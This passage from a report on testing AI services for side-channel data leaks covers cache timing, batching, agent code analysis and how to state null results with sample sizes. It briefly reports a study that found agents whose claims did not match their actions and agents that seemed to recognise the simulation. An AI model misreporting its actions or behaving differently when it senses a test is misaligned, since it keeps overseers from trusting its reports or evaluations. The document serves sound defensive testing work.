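| Block the release if | t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 |
| Check on the test | A copy of the service with cache sharing switched on must fail |
| Run again after | Any change to the cache, batching, server routing or model |

The test itself needs checking because a test that can no longer detect a channel will always pass. For example, if somebody shortens the prompt to save money, the cache may no longer change the delay enough to measure.

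A team running 20 such tests at the 5 percent level would average one false alarm per release, and people would soon ignore the results. With a cut-off of 4.5, the team would average about one false alarm every 7,000 releases.

When a system changes, the team should choose which tests to repeat based on what changed. If the team adds a cache, it should run timing tests between accounts. If it adds a tool, it should record the tool's requests and check what the tool adds to the model's input. If the training data changes, the team should retrain the classifier that looks for proxies, because the old classifier may not recognise new proxies.

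Batching, which processes several requests together, can change a model's answers as well as its timing. Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in groups of eight and one at a time. Of the 2,658 secret-prompt pairs that leaked in at least one condition, 342 leaked in only one. One secret leaked only when the prompts ran in groups, so a team that tested prompts singly would have declared it safe. In ordinary software, build settings can also affect whether a leak is detectable. Reparaz and colleagues' documentation includes a program that shows a timing leak when built without optimisation, but no detectable leak when built with it.

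### What each approach can miss

A tool can also compare two runs by proof, without executing the program. The one in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (2016) builds a program that simulates two executions of the original, then tries to prove that they can't differ in the ways its timing model covers. A successful proof also covers inputs that nobody has tested.

Design analysis is especially useful for rare events. If an agent leaks a document in one request out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests has less than a 10 percent chance of triggering the leak. The analyser in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) reads an agent's source code and lists the paths by which sensitive data could reach a tool, a stored memory or another agent. It could list the rare path before anyone triggers it. But the list only describes where data goes, so an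 analyst would have to check separately whether delays reveal information.

Measurement can find a channel that nobody has identified. A classifier given the size and timing of every packet might detect a pause that no designer knew about, and the team could then look for the cause. But the tester must have recorded the right signal and varied the right secret. If the tester recorded only packet sizes, no analysis will find the pause. If every test account uses English, the experiment can't show that replies in French have a recognisable rhythm.

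A matrix and measurement can each help fill gaps in the other. Testers can use the matrix to decide which secrets to vary and how to create rare conditions, such as a full queue. An unexplained difference in a measurement may mean that the matrix is missing a row.

### Outside testers and null results

Outsiders are less likely to share the designers' assumptions, and they have less reason to hope that a test finds nothing. They also use the service as customers do, with its real servers and settings, while internal testers may use a simplified copy. But outsiders usually can't set real customers' secrets or see why a delay occurred. A provider could help by giving them two test accounts and confirming afterwards which requests used the cache.

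Using two outside teams can expose problems in the tests themselves. The Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes built separate test systems for their joint study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which examined data leaks in 12 everyday tasks with no attacker. When people reviewed the results, they found three problems that a score from one automated system could have hidden: agents whose claims didn't match their actions, agents that seemed to recognise the simulation, and cases that the automated judges had interpreted poorly.

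A test that finds no leak needs to be reported with its sample size, because a small test can miss large leaks. In the clinic example, suppose the two groups have the same measured average. With 100 runs per group, the 95 percent margin of error is about 11 milliseconds, so the test can't rule out the 10-millisecond leak. The margin falls to 3.5 milliseconds with 1,000 runs per group and 1.1 milliseconds with 10,000.

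The result also depends on who is measuring, so it should be stated with its observer. Suppose most of the 40-millisecond variation comes from the tester's home internet connection, and someone who rents a computer beside the clinic's server sees only 4 milliseconds. With the same 100 runs per group, that person would get a t of about 18.

The statement "We found no timing leak" is of little use without details of what was measured, from where and how precisely. A more useful report might read: "On 3 March 2026, from an ordinary customer account in Leeds, we timed 1,000 replies about patients with a file and 1,000 about patients without one. The averages differed by 0.4 milliseconds, with a margin of error of 3.5 milliseconds. We did not measure packet sizes or test from inside the data centre."
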